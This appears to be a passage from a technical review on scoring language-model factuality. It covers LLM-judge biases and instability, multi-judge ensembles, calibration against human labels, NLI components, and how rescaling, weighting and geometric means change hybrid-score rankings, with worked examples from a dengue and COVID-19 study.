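Random replacements are an extreme test. Lee and colleagues kept the type of answer the same, such as replacing one person with another, but a question about the best goalkeeper could still get a reference naming somebody who isn't a footballer. Real references are rarely that far off, but some go out of date or apply only to one country. In a study like Hasan's, a judge trained on later advice about masks might mark down an answer that correctly repeats a passage from early 2020. An evaluator can test for this by deliberately changing a few references and checking whether the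 verdicts change too.

### Biases and unstable ratings

**Favouring its own or related models.** The size of this bias varies a lot. *UDA* (2025) found that, on one collection of difficult prompts, models rated their own answers anywhere from 38% lower to 90% higher than other judges did. In *Play Favorites* (2025), several GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, and GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from the same company. Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The bias was small, but it was about as large as a 0.02 difference in score between two leading models, so it could change their order.

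These results come from older models, and newer ones vary. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) reports no such leniency in GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro or a Claude judge, citing as evidence that each agreed least with experts on answers from its own company's models. This isn't quite proof, since excessive leniency could also lower agreement. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites another 2026 study that found a preference for related models, even with detailed rubrics. The safest remedy is a judge from a company whose models aren't in the test. Reference answers also help, because they give the judge something to go on besides familiar style.

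**Evaluators may reward length and confidence.** *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* describes how an evaluator might prefer a confident, detailed answer that wrongly names Sydney as Australia's capital to one that just says "Canberra". After training on preference labels from people and model judges, five of the study's seven models gave a larger share of answers with noticeable factual errors, in one case 23.8%, up from 18.2%. GPT-4o-mini measured those errors from memory, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the increase is worrying for anyone who uses general preference ratings to measure accuracy.

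Evaluators can write the rubric to counter a judge's bias towards long, confident answers. For example, the first rubric from *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* includes an instruction not to penalise a correct answer for being brief or cautious. They can also check whether longer answers get higher ratings than equally accurate short ones, and correct for any difference.

Some judges use only a few of the scores available to them. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), judges rated solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Two Qwen models gave most solutions a score near 10, while two OpenAI models used much more of the scale. Similarly, in the Expedia study, Claude 3 Haiku gave an average rating of 5.00 to correct summaries and 4.65 to summaries with an error in every sentence. A judge like this adds almost the same amount to every hybrid score, so it has little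 effect on the ranking.

Ratings can also change from one run to the next. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten ratings of each answer and found that at least one in five differed from the judge's most common rating. Averaging several runs reduces this problem and breaks some of the ties. Clearer tasks also make verdicts more consistent. When Han and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 300 answers again, it repeated 99.7% of its verdicts with a reference and 97.3% without one. These figures don't measure accuracy, since a judge can repeat a wrong verdict.

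**Sensitivity to wording.** In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, different prompts raised or lowered the scores but had little effect on their order, with rank correlations above 0.9. This shift matters more for flagging answers than for ranking models, because a threshold of 5 may stop working after a small change to the prompt.

Asking for reasons can have a larger effect. Jing and colleagues tested summaries in which every sentence contained a fact from outside the source. GPT-4 gave them an average of 1.29 when it had to explain its rating, but 2.16 when it gave only a number. An evaluator should therefore choose the final prompt before setting a threshold, and test it on both good and bad answers.

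Replacing the judge with a different model is a harsher test of stability than a provider's update to the same model. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro marked 504 of 1,116 answers correct using reference answers, and GPT-5.5 marked 505. The overall result was very stable, although the two judges may have disagreed about some individual answers.

The choice of judge can matter far more when the judge has no reference answers, as it did when Han and Kim ranked systems from Chatbot Arena. An evaluator can guard against updates to the judge model by using a dated version, where the company offers one, and by keeping a set of human-labelled answers for the judge to grade again after any change.

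### Using several judges

Averaging several judges cancels some random errors, but it doesn't help when they all make the same mistake. Zhou and Lin measured this using 214 claims with altered numbers that GPT-4o had recognised as false. Their three judges, which had no references, all accepted the same 15.9% of these claims. If their errors had been independent, all three would have accepted only about 5%. Zhou and Lin also cite a 2026 paper by Guneet Kohli on this problem, *Nine judges, two effective votes*.

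In the full test with altered numbers, requiring a unanimous vote reduced the share of false claims accepted from 42.7% to 20.1%, but it also reduced the share of true claims accepted from 58.1% to 27.3%. Sending only the disagreements to a person wouldn't catch the remaining false claims, because every judge accepted them.

To catch false acceptances, Zhou and Lin use a reference to check every claim the majority accepts. This removed all the false acceptances and needed about half as many reference-based verdicts as checking every claim would. True claims that the majority had wrongly rejected stayed rejected, though, so the method is better for blocking false statements than for estimating a model's accuracy.

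Weighting the judges can bring a modest gain. *JudgeMoE* learns different weights for different answers. It raised the average Spearman correlation by 0.039 over the best single judge and was better in 12 of 16 tests.

Judges can also agree with each other but disagree with people. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five judges with three people on questions about culture. For ratings of answer quality, the average correlation between a judge and a person was 88% as high as between two people. On two more subjective questions, it was only 58% and 66% as high.

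### Calibrating a judge on human labels

If people grade a sample of the answers, an evaluator can estimate how the judge's ratings differ from theirs and correct its ratings of the rest. Bridge, a method developed by Maia Polo and colleagues, assumes that people and the judge respond to the same underlying quality, but that the judge may exaggerate differences in quality and may reward other features such as length.

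For a pass-or-fail verdict, Bridge first converts the judge's probability of a pass, p, into a score that can take any value:

z = ln(p / (1 − p))

It then removes the effect of the extra feature and rescales the result:

h = (z − g·x) / b

Here x is the feature, g is how much the judge rewards it, and b is how much the judge exaggerates differences in quality. The estimated probability that a person would pass the answer is

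P = 1 / (1 + e^(a − h))

where a measures how strict people are. Bridge estimates a, b and g from the answers that people have graded.

Suppose the judge gives an answer a 95% chance of passing, so z is 2.94. If b is 2, a is 0 and length has no effect, h is 1.47 and the corrected probability is 81%. If the answer is 100 words longer than average and the extra length raises z by 0.6, h falls to 1.17 and the corrected probability to 76%.

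Bridge works with any judge, because it needs only the ratings. For scales with more than two levels, it estimates a separate cut-off between each pair of neighbouring scores. Maia Polo and colleagues tested it with six judges and two sets of human ratings. The corrected ratings agreed better with the human ones, even when the correction didn't include length or any other feature.

The correction moves the judge's ratings closer to the human labels, whatever those labels measure. If the labelers prefer the confident answer about Sydney, Bridge will reproduce that preference. For a factual score, the labels should therefore come from people who checked the facts, not from users who chose the answer they liked best.

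Researchers can also use human labels to decide when the judge shouldn't give a verdict. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) let the judge answer from memory if its uncertainty is low. Otherwise it searches the web and tries again, and if it is still too uncertain, it leaves the answer for a person. They use the labelled sample to set both uncertainty thresholds so that the error rate among accepted verdicts should stay below a chosen limit.

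The method accounts for sampling error. If 10 of 100 accepted verdicts are wrong, the true error rate could be as high as about 16% at a confidence level of 95%, so these thresholds would meet a limit of 20% but not one of 15%. With a limit of 20%, Qwen3-14B could judge about 45% of the answers to one set of trivia questions without searching. Strictly speaking, the guarantee holds only for thresholds fixed in advance, so Badshah and colleagues also provide a more conservative version that accounts for trying many thresholds.

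### Small trained judges

A small model can judge answers better than a much larger one if it learns the exact distinction the evaluator cares about. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B separately for each of six criteria, including hallucination and correctness. For each labelled answer, another model wrote a similar answer that should get the opposite label, and a third model checked it. Qwen3-8B then learned both to label single answers and to choose between the two versions.

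The table gives F1 scores, averaged over the two labels:

| Judge | Hallucination | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 88.7% | 78.5% |
| GPT 5.6 | 87.5% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 91.0% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on single answers | 94.9% | 94.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on single answers and pairs | 99.6% | 97.7% |

Ordinary training on labelled answers accounts for most of the improvement in correctness, and the pairs add a bit more. However, the test answers came from the same datasets as the training answers, and the larger models had no examples to learn from. In one of those datasets, HaluEval, wrong answers tend to be longer, so the trained judge may have learned clues, such as length, that wouldn't help elsewhere. An evaluator who trains a judge on answers about dengue should test it on another disease before using it more widely.

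### When the judge can replace the NLI component

Studies disagree about whether a judge is better than an entailment model partly because they use very different judges. In the Expedia study, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B were better than the NLI model HHEM at telling faithful summaries from unfaithful ones. But HHEM was more sensitive to errors than Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3 Haiku. Llama 3.1 8B gave even correct summaries an average score of only 2.62, and Haiku gave nearly everything a high score.

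How well a model detects errors also depends on the type of error. HHEM gave summaries an average of 4.25 when they were correct, 1.55 when every sentence contradicted the source, and 3.27 when every sentence added a fact not in the source. It therefore missed many of the additions, while GPT-4 rated the summaries containing them 1.29. Training HHEM on artificial examples of such additions lowered its rating to 1.08, so the weakness was not inherent in the NLI approach. Too much of this training also made it reject harmless creative wording.

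Judges also have difficulty with true additions. In *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) took correct news summaries and added either a true or a false detail that wasn't in the article. For example, they described Belfast as a city in the United Kingdom or in America. The judge had to decide whether each summary was faithful, contained a true addition or contained a false one.

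GPT-4o's F1 was only 0.46, compared with 0.32 for guessing. It struggled mainly with additions that were true but unsupported by the article, because its own knowledge made the lack of support harder to notice. Searching for evidence raised its F1 to 0.50. Qi and colleagues also tried four hybrids that each paired a faithfulness checker with a factuality checker. These scored between 0.34 and 0.39, so combining two specialised tools isn't automatically better than using one judge.

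The third reason for the disagreement is that an NLI model always has a reference, while many judges have to rely on what they learned in training. In Han and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5.5 would look like an excellent or a mediocre component depending only on whether it had the calculated answer. Hasan's study can't help settle the disagreement because its judge ratings were artificial.

If a strong judge is given the same passage as the NLI component and asked whether the passage supports each claim, it already performs the same task, so adding an NLI score mostly counts the same evidence twice. The NLI score may still help correct some of the judge's mistakes, but the evaluator should test this on labelled answers before giving it half the weight.

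NLI models are still faster and cheaper to run than many LLM judges. In the Expedia study, HHEM took 0.007 seconds per summary, while GPT-4 took 6.8 seconds and cost about 4.5 cents when it explained its rating. Cheaper judges have since reduced the difference in cost, and GPT-4o-mini already cost only 0.03 cents in the same study. Jing and colleagues recommend using a fast model for the first check and a stronger judge to help people review the results.

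Alternatively, the NLI model can check whether the answer is faithful to the passage, while the judge checks its accuracy against a separate answer key or evidence from a search. If an answer correctly described later advice on masks, the NLI model could classify it as contradicting the old passage, and the judge could rate it as correct. An evaluator who looked at both scores before adding them would know that the passage needs updating.

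## Putting three measurements on one scale

The three components come in different units, so an evaluator has to rescale them before adding them up. The rescaling can change a component's influence on the total as much as the weights do.

### Why the raw numbers can't be added

In Hasan's study, entailment scores run from 1 to 5. If an evaluator multiplied them by 0.5 and the cosines by 0.3 without rescaling either, changing an answer's label from contradiction to entailment would add 2 points to the total. Raising its cosine from 0.60 to 0.80, a big change for an answer on the right subject, would add only 0.06.

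Two components can also use very different parts of the same range. The cosines for each of Hasan's four models have a standard deviation of only 0.03 to 0.05. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared six embedding models on 1,379 sentence pairs and found that where the cosines cluster depends on the embedding model. Human raters gave 24.5% of the pairs a similarity of at least 0.8 out of 1. The cosine reached 0.8 for 17.5% of the pairs with one embedding model, 84.5% with another, and 26.9% with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which Hasan used. Yet all six ranked the pairs about equally well, so they differ mainly in scale.

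Judge ratings take only a few values, and lenient judges use even fewer, so ties are common. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, one judge using a 1 to 5 scale gave the better and worse answers the same rating in 69% of pairs.

### Four ways to rescale

**Fixed-range rescaling** uses the lowest and highest values that the scale allows, L and U:

n = (x − L) / (U − L)

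On a scale from 0 to 1, a rating x from 1 to 5 becomes (x − 1)/4. A cosine x can range from −1 to 1, so it becomes (x + 1)/2. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, rescale cosines this way and convert a judge's verdicts of "incorrect", "not sure" and "correct" to 0, 0.5 and 1.

**Min-max normalisation** uses the same formula, but L and U are the lowest and highest values in the sample.

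**Z-scores** measure how many standard deviations a value is from the sample's average:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

**Ranks** keep only the order. If r is an answer's position among N answers, counting from the lowest, then

n = (r − 1) / (N − 1)

The table shows what each method does to five cosines:

| Cosine | Fixed range | Min-max | Z-score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.00 | −1.55 | 0.00 |
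| 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.40 | −0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.55 | 1.00 |

The first three methods only shift and stretch the values. Ranks change the spacing, so the gap between 0.60 and 0.68 counts no more than the gap between 0.68 and 0.70, though it is four times as large. Z-scores have no fixed limits, but an evaluator can map them to values between 0 and 1 with the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), as *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) does.

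None of these methods can make a rating scale more meaningful. In European Commission training slides titled *Step 4 Normalisation*, Domínguez-Torreiro (2023) warns that equal gaps between ratings don't necessarily represent equal differences in quality. Rescaling ratings of 1, 3 and 5 puts the 3 halfway between the other two, even if answers rated 3 are nearly as bad as those rated 1.

### Rescaling changes the weights

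The cosines in the table span 0.2. Min-max normalisation stretches them to run from 0 to 1, which multiplies every difference by five. With a weight of 0.3, the gap between the lowest and highest cosines then changes the final score by 0.30 instead of 0.06. The evaluator could get the same effect by keeping the raw cosines and raising their weight to 1.5.

Bouchard and Chauhan's formula halves the differences instead, so the same gap is worth 0.03. The choice of method therefore changes the influence of similarity tenfold, even with the same answers and nominal weight. Bouchard and Chauhan can compensate for this because they fit their weights to graded answers, but a designer who picks weights by hand may not notice the problem.

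Differences in scaling also make weights hard to copy from one hybrid score to another. Chen and Eger apply min-max normalisation to both NLI and similarity scores before mixing them, so their weights would have a different effect on raw cosines.

Changing the limits used to rescale indicators can alter a country ranking even when the weights stay the same, as Kelemen, Szabó and colleagues (2024) show in *A sensitivity analysis of composite indicators*. The Environmental Performance Index, which ranks 180 countries on 40 indicators, scores a habitat indicator on a range from 0 to 1, but the countries' actual values run from 0.252 to 0.786. Using those two values as the limits nearly doubled the indicator's influence, and some countries moved up or down four places overall. In a European index of digital progress, lowering the upper limit for the share of companies using AI from 75% to 39%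 put Denmark ahead of Finland in first place.

Z-scores give every component the same standard deviation, so the nominal weights are a better guide to each component's influence. But they also give more influence to a component whose scores vary little, which isn't always desirable. If all the answers are on topic, their cosines may differ mostly because of wording, and rescaling magnifies those differences. Similarly, if a lenient judge gives only 4s and 5s, min-max normalisation turns them into 0s and 1s, so a slight preference counts as much as the difference between a false answer and a perfect one.

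### One new answer can change every score

Min-max normalisation also makes each score depend on the other answers in the sample. For example, one answer might have a rescaled entailment score of 0.50 and a cosine of 0.80, and another 0.65 and 0.70. With the five cosines in the table, those cosines rescale to 1 and 0.5. If entailment has a weight of 0.5, similarity has a weight of 0.3 and the judge is left out, the first answer scores 0.550 and the second 0.475.

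Adding an off-topic answer with a cosine of 0.10 widens the range of cosines from 0.2 to 0.7 and raises the second answer's similarity score from 0.5 to 0.86. The second answer now wins by 0.582 to 0.550, although neither answer has changed.

Adding a model to a comparison can have the same effect, because its answers may include a new lowest or highest value. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a standard guide to country rankings, therefore advises recalculating the old scores when new data change the limits. Z-scores don't avoid the problem, because the off-topic answer lowers the average cosine from 0.70 to 0.60 and more than triples the standard deviation.

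An evaluator can reduce the effect of extreme values by trimming them first. The handbook describes an environmental index that replaces the lowest and highest 2.5% of values with the nearest remaining value. Setting the limits on one collection of answers and keeping them for all later ones, as *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* does, is safer still. Later values can then fall below 0 or above 1, so the evaluator has to decide whether to clip them to that range.

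### Which scale the HFS used

It isn't clear how Hasan rescaled the similarity scores. The paper describes all three components as normalised, but the formula marks only the entailment and judge scores as normalised. The published averages let us work out what each option would imply.

The entailment part is the easiest to reconstruct. Individual answers scored anywhere from 1 to 5, so min-max normalisation and fixed-range rescaling both give (NLI − 1)/4. Hasan can't have normalised the four models' averages instead, because Gemini Pro had the highest average and would have got at least 0.5 from entailment alone, which is more than its whole HFS of 0.405.

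GPT-4's average entailment score of 2.24 becomes 0.31, which contributes 0.155 to its HFS. Subtracting this from 0.409 leaves 0.254 for similarity and the judge. If Hasan used raw cosines, similarity contributed 0.3 × 0.701 = 0.210, and the remaining 0.044 implies an average judge score of 0.22. The same calculation for all four models gives:

| Model | HFS | Left after entailment | Average cosine | Implied judge average with raw cosines |
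|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.409 | 0.254 | 0.701 | 0.22 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.405 | 0.207 | 0.672 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3 | 0.453 | 0.266 | 0.717 | 0.25 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.317 | 0.751 | 0.46 |

If the score used raw cosines, nearly all of Gemini Pro's answers must have had the lowest possible judge rating. This is possible because the ratings in this run were artificial, but generating them this way would be odd. The ratings would also account for 0.086 of Mistral-7B's 0.102 lead over Gemini Pro.

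Alternatively, the artificial ratings may have had about the same average for every model, and Hasan may have stretched the cosines. With entailment's contribution subtracted, Mistral-7B's score is 0.110 higher than Gemini Pro's. Dividing by similarity's weight of 0.3 gives a difference of 0.37 in rescaled similarity, which is 4.6 times the difference between their cosines. A straight line fitted to all four models gives a stretch of about 4.5. Min-max normalisation would stretch the cosines this much if the 400 values spanned about 0.22, which is plausible given their small standard deviations.

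Hasan's reported correlation of 0.735 between similarity and the HFS favours the second explanation. The published averages and standard deviations imply that the cosines have a standard deviation of about 0.049 across all 400 answers, and the effect sizes imply about 0.19 for the HFS. Suppose the artificial ratings were unrelated to the other components. The two explanations then lead to different correlations:

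- With raw cosines, similarity adds so little variation to the HFS that it would need a correlation of about 0.91 with entailment to reach 0.735. Even then, the correlation between entailment and the HFS would be about 0.79, well below the published 0.906.
- With cosines stretched 4.5 times, a correlation of 0.55 between similarity and entailment gives about 0.74 for similarity and 0.91 for entailment, which match the published figures closely.

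This doesn't settle the question, because the program that generated the ratings could have used the other scores. But the choice matters for the ranking. If the judge ratings were equal, raw cosines would put Gemini Pro ahead of GPT-4 by 0.034, while stretched cosines would cut that lead to about 0.003. Anyone who publishes a hybrid score should therefore report the rescaling formula and its limits along with the weights.

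### Checking that higher means better

On every component, a higher value must mean a better answer. This is easy to get wrong because many tools, such as Sinha's embedding score, measure risk instead of quality. Hasan's judges were supposed to rate "hallucination presence" as 1, 3 or 5. A 5 could mean that the answer is full of hallucinations or that it has none.

The European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* includes these adjustments in the same step as rescaling. The evaluator reverses a score that runs from 0 to 1 by subtracting it from 1, and reverses a z-score by changing its sign. If the evaluator forgets to reverse a 0-to-1 judge score with a weight of 0.2, a perfect rating adds 0 instead of 0.2 and the worst rating adds 0.2 instead of 0.

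A simple test is to score a few answers that are clearly right and a few that are clearly wrong, including some that are off topic. Each component should give the right answers higher scores on average. Correlations between components can also reveal a mistake. In Domínguez-Torreiro's example, employment and long-term unemployment have a correlation of −0.74 across countries, which becomes 0.74 after reversing unemployment. A negative correlation doesn't prove an error, though, since two components can move in opposite directions for good reasons.

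### Calibrating each component to the chance of being correct

A similarity score of 0.7 and a judge score of 0.7 may not mean the same thing, even when both scales have the same direction and range. Calibration converts each score into the probability that the answer is correct. This requires a sample of answers that people have graded.

Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, describe two ways to do this. The simpler one divides the graded answers into groups with similar scores and uses each group's average quality as the new score. If 60% of the answers with cosines between 0.70 and 0.75 are correct, a new answer in that range gets 0.60. The drawback is that a higher cosine can end up with a lower score if one group happens to do badly. Their second method, based on isotonic regression,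 avoids this by fitting a curve that never reverses the order. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) also mentions Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a·x + b)))

Here x is the component's score, and the graded answers determine a and b.

For a judge with three possible ratings, the evaluator can replace each rating with the fraction of answers at that rating that are correct. Suppose 10% of the answers rated 1 are correct, 30% of those rated 3 and 85% of those rated 5. The ratings become 0.10, 0.30 and 0.85, so the evaluator doesn't have to assume that a 3 is halfway between a 1 and a 5.

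Calibration also limits the influence of a weak component. If accuracy rises only from 55% for the lowest cosines to 65% for the highest, calibrated similarity ranges from 0.55 to 0.65, while min-max normalisation would stretch it from 0 to 1. On HaluEval, where cosines hardly separated right answers from wrong ones, calibrated similarity would be almost constant and have little effect on the ranking.

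Tacheny fitted curves that convert cosines into human similarity ratings. For all-MiniLM-L6-v2, this reduced the average gap between the score and the human ratings from 0.084 to about 0.025 on new sentence pairs from the same collection. On two collections with different rating instructions, the same curves increased the gap from about 0.05 to 0.09 on one and 0.14 on the other. Tacheny notes that these scores estimate how similar people would find two texts, not whether an answer is correct. As with Bridge, the grades used to fit a factual score have to measure accuracy.

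A calibration can also be right on average but wrong for particular topics. In Hasan's study, a cosine of 0.70 might indicate a correct answer more often for dengue than for COVID-19. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) addresses this by calibrating scores within groups as well as overall. To do this, an evaluator would need enough graded answers for each disease, which a set of 100 questions may not provide.

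The combined score also needs calibration. Suppose half of all answers are correct and two checks each give an answer an 80% chance of being correct. If the checks are independent, the combined chance is about 94%, but averaging them gives only 80%. The average may be about right if both checks rely on the same evidence.

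## How weights and the rule of combination change the result

Rescaling a component changes its effective weight, so the weights in a formula are only a rough guide to how much each component matters. The combination rule also matters, because a sum lets a high score on one component make up for a low score on another, while a product or a veto limits this.

### Effective weights

A component's effective weight is the share of the variation in the final score that it supplies. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, trace the measure to research on psychological tests in the late 1960s. For a component n with nominal weight w in a score S,

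effective weight = w · cov(n, S) / var(S)

The variance, var(S), is the square of the standard deviation of S. The covariance, cov(n, S), is positive if n and S tend to rise and fall together. Effective weights always sum to 1. The weighted components add up to S, so their covariances with S add up to the covariance of S with itself, which is var(S).

Papers rarely publish covariances, but the formula can also be written with a correlation r and two standard deviations:

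effective weight = w · r · σₙ / σₛ

For entailment in the HFS, this gives 0.5 × 0.906 × 0.28 / 0.19, or about 0.67. Entailment has half the nominal weight but supplies about two thirds of the variation. The 0.28 comes from the spread of the four models' entailment scores after rescaling. The 0.19 is inferred from Hasan's effect sizes, so the result could be off by a few percentage points.

The shares of the other two components depend on whether Hasan used raw cosines or stretched them about 4.5 times, which fits the published correlations better. The judge's share is whatever remains:

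| Component | Nominal weight | Effective weight with raw cosines | Effective weight with stretched cosines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Similarity | 30% | 6% | 26% |
| Judge | 20% | 27% | 7% |

Effective weights can differ from nominal weights even when all the components are on the same scale. If three uncorrelated components have the same standard deviation, their effective weights are proportional to the squares of their nominal weights. Nominal weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 then give effective weights of 65.8%, 23.7% and 10.5%. To get effective weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, a designer has to use nominal weights proportional to the square roots of those percentages, which are about 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26 when scaled to sum to 1.

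### Components that overlap

Correlations between components also change how much each one influences the combined score. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. All three have the same standard deviation, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, and publications are uncorrelated with either. The effective weights are 23% for publications and 39% for each of the other two, although the formula assigns a third to each.

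The same thing can happen in a hybrid factual score, because entailment and similarity both compare the answer with the reference. Hasan's published figures are consistent with a correlation of about 0.55 between them. If an evaluator standardised all three components and weighted them equally, and the judge's ratings were uncorrelated with the other two, the ratings would have an effective weight of 24% and the other components 38% each.

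The OECD handbook calls this double counting and says a common response is to give correlated components less weight, but it warns against doing so automatically. In an index of how ready businesses were for the internet, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, but an analyst might still regard them as separate achievements. Entailment and similarity could likewise be correlated simply because good answers do well on both. Whether to reduce their weights depends on what they are supposed to measure, which the correlation doesn't show.

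Effective weights can be negative, which is a drawback. Suppose two components have equal standard deviations, a correlation of −0.5, and nominal weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Their effective weights are 108% and −8%. Answers that do better on the second component tend to have lower totals, even though its nominal weight is positive.

Paruolo and colleagues therefore prefer a measure that is never negative, the average fall in the total's variance if one component were held fixed. If the component and the total are linearly related, this is their squared correlation. For entailment in the HFS it is 82%, more than the effective weight of 67%, because it also includes variation that entailment shares with the other components. Similarity's squared correlation is 54%, so the figures sum to more than 100%. The effective weight is better for dividing the total among its components, and the squared correlation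 is better for finding out how well one component could replace the total.

Paruolo and colleagues applied their measure to six indices, including the Human Development Index and two university rankings. The nominal weights hardly ever matched the components' actual importance. In most cases, no set of positive weights could have produced the stated importance, because the components were too closely related. A designer who finds such a mismatch may therefore have to change the components or the rule of combination.

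### Weights as exchange rates

In a sum, weights also set how far a gain in one component can offset a loss in another. In the HFS, an answer gains 0.25 when its entailment label changes from contradiction to neutral, while the judge can add at most 0.20. So if two answers are equally similar to the reference, a neutral answer with the worst judge rating scores higher than a contradicted answer with the best rating. This ranking may be right if the reference is reliable and the judge works from memory, but it is probably wrong if the reference is an outdated passage about masks.

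The OECD handbook describes weights as value judgements, whatever method produces them. This includes equal weights, which may be used only because nobody had a good basis for choosing others.

The handbook compares several sets of weights on an index of countries' technological achievement. South Korea comes fifth with equal weights but second with weights from a method in which experts compare the indicators two at a time. That method gives more than 20% of the weight each to technology exports and university education, where Korea does well. Finland comes first with every set of weights. Changing the weights can show which places in a ranking depend on them.

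### How the weights reorder Hasan's models

Hasan's data can be tested the same way without the artificial judge ratings. Give rescaled entailment a weight of w and the raw cosine a weight of 1 − w:

S = w · entailment + (1 − w) · similarity

The models' averages on the two components are:

| Model | Entailment | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.380 | 0.751 |
| Llama-3 | 0.375 | 0.717 |
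| GPT-4 | 0.310 | 0.701 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.395 | 0.672 |

Gemini Pro has the highest entailment score and the lowest similarity, so its place depends on w. It overtakes another model when its lead on entailment, multiplied by w, exceeds its deficit on similarity, multiplied by 1 − w. Against GPT-4, the lead is 0.085 and the deficit is 0.029, so the two are level when w is 0.029/(0.085 + 0.029), or about 0.25. The same calculation for the other models gives every point at which the ranking changes. The last column repeats it with the cosines stretched 4.5 times:

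| Gemini Pro's place | w with raw cosines | w with stretched cosines |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth | below 0.25 | below 0.60 |
| Third | 0.25 to 0.69 | 0.60 to 0.91 |
| Second | 0.69 to 0.84 | 0.91 to 0.96 |
| First | above 0.84 | above 0.96 |

Gemini Pro can therefore finish anywhere from first to last. The other three models always keep the same order, because Mistral-7B beats Llama-3 on both components and Llama-3 beats GPT-4 on both. Positive weights cannot reverse the order of two models when one scores higher on every component. An evaluator can check for such pairs before debating the weights.

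Dropping the judge from the HFS and keeping the ratio of the other two weights gives w = 0.625. Mistral-7B and Llama-3 remain first and second, but Gemini Pro moves ahead of GPT-4. With stretched cosines, Gemini Pro's lead is only about 0.004, so the two are effectively tied, as they were in Hasan's ranking. Mistral-7B's first place doesn't depend on the artificial ratings, though it could still depend on answer length or style.

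These calculations treat the averages as exact. Gemini Pro leads Mistral-7B on entailment by 0.015, but the standard error of that gap is about 0.045 if the answers are independent. A new set of questions could easily reverse the lead, and Mistral-7B would then probably come first at any weight. The lead also depends on giving neutral answers half credit. A published ranking should therefore show how each model's place changes over a reasonable range of weights, and how uncertain it is given the sample of questions.

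### Adding and multiplying

A weighted sum treats a loss on one component as equivalent to a gain on another, however bad the loss. A weighted geometric mean multiplies the components instead, using the weights as powers:

G = n₁^w₁ · n₂^w₂ · n₃^w₃

Suppose a reference gives 2023 as the year of Bangladesh's deadliest dengue outbreak. One answer copies it almost word for word but gives 2019. Another is correct, but it uses different wording and adds details that the reference doesn't mention. With Hasan's weights, they might score as follows:

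| Answer | Entailment | Similarity | Judge | Sum | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy with the wrong year | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Correct answer in other words | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The sum can't tell the two answers apart, but the geometric mean puts the false one far behind.

The OECD handbook gives an example with four equally weighted indicators. A country with scores of 21, 1, 1 and 1 has the same ordinary average as one with four 6s, but its geometric mean is only 2.14. Raising one of its 1s to 2 increases the geometric mean by 19%, while raising one of the other country's 6s to 7 adds 4%. Under a geometric mean, a country or an answer therefore gains most by improving its weakest score.

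The worst problem with multiplying is that a single component of 0 makes the final score 0, whatever the other components are. If a contradiction label counts as 0, every answer with that label scores 0. In Hasan's study that would be about a third of the answers, many of which the NLI model may have labelled wrongly. Min-max normalisation has a similar effect, because it always turns the lowest value in the sample into 0. The answer with the lowest cosine would then score 0 even if its cosine was 0.60 and its other components were high.

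An evaluator can avoid this by replacing zeros with a small number, but the size of that number affects the result. With an entailment weight of 0.5, replacing a zero entailment score with 0.01 multiplies the rest of the score by 0.10, while replacing it with 0.05 multiplies the rest by 0.22.

The power also changes how much credit a neutral answer gets. If entailment has a weight of 0.5, half credit becomes the square root of 0.5, or 0.71. Applying this power to each answer's entailment score before averaging gives Mistral-7B and Llama-3 about 0.53, Gemini Pro 0.47 and GPT-4 0.44. Gemini Pro has the most contradictions, so it falls from first to third on its best component, even though the labels and nominal weights are the same.

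Adding 0.2 to every cosine can change the order of the answers if the component scores are multiplied, but not if they are summed. Doubling every cosine can change the order only if the scores are summed. An evaluator who switches between the two rules should therefore check the normalisation again.

### Vetoes and majority rules

Some errors shouldn't be offset by high scores on other measures. An answer that recommends a dangerous dose is unacceptable, however similar it is to the reference. The OECD handbook treats the geometric mean as a halfway solution because it still allows some compensation. A stricter option is a veto. For example, the evaluator could give an answer 0 if the NLI model's probability of contradiction is above 0.5, and use the weighted sum otherwise.

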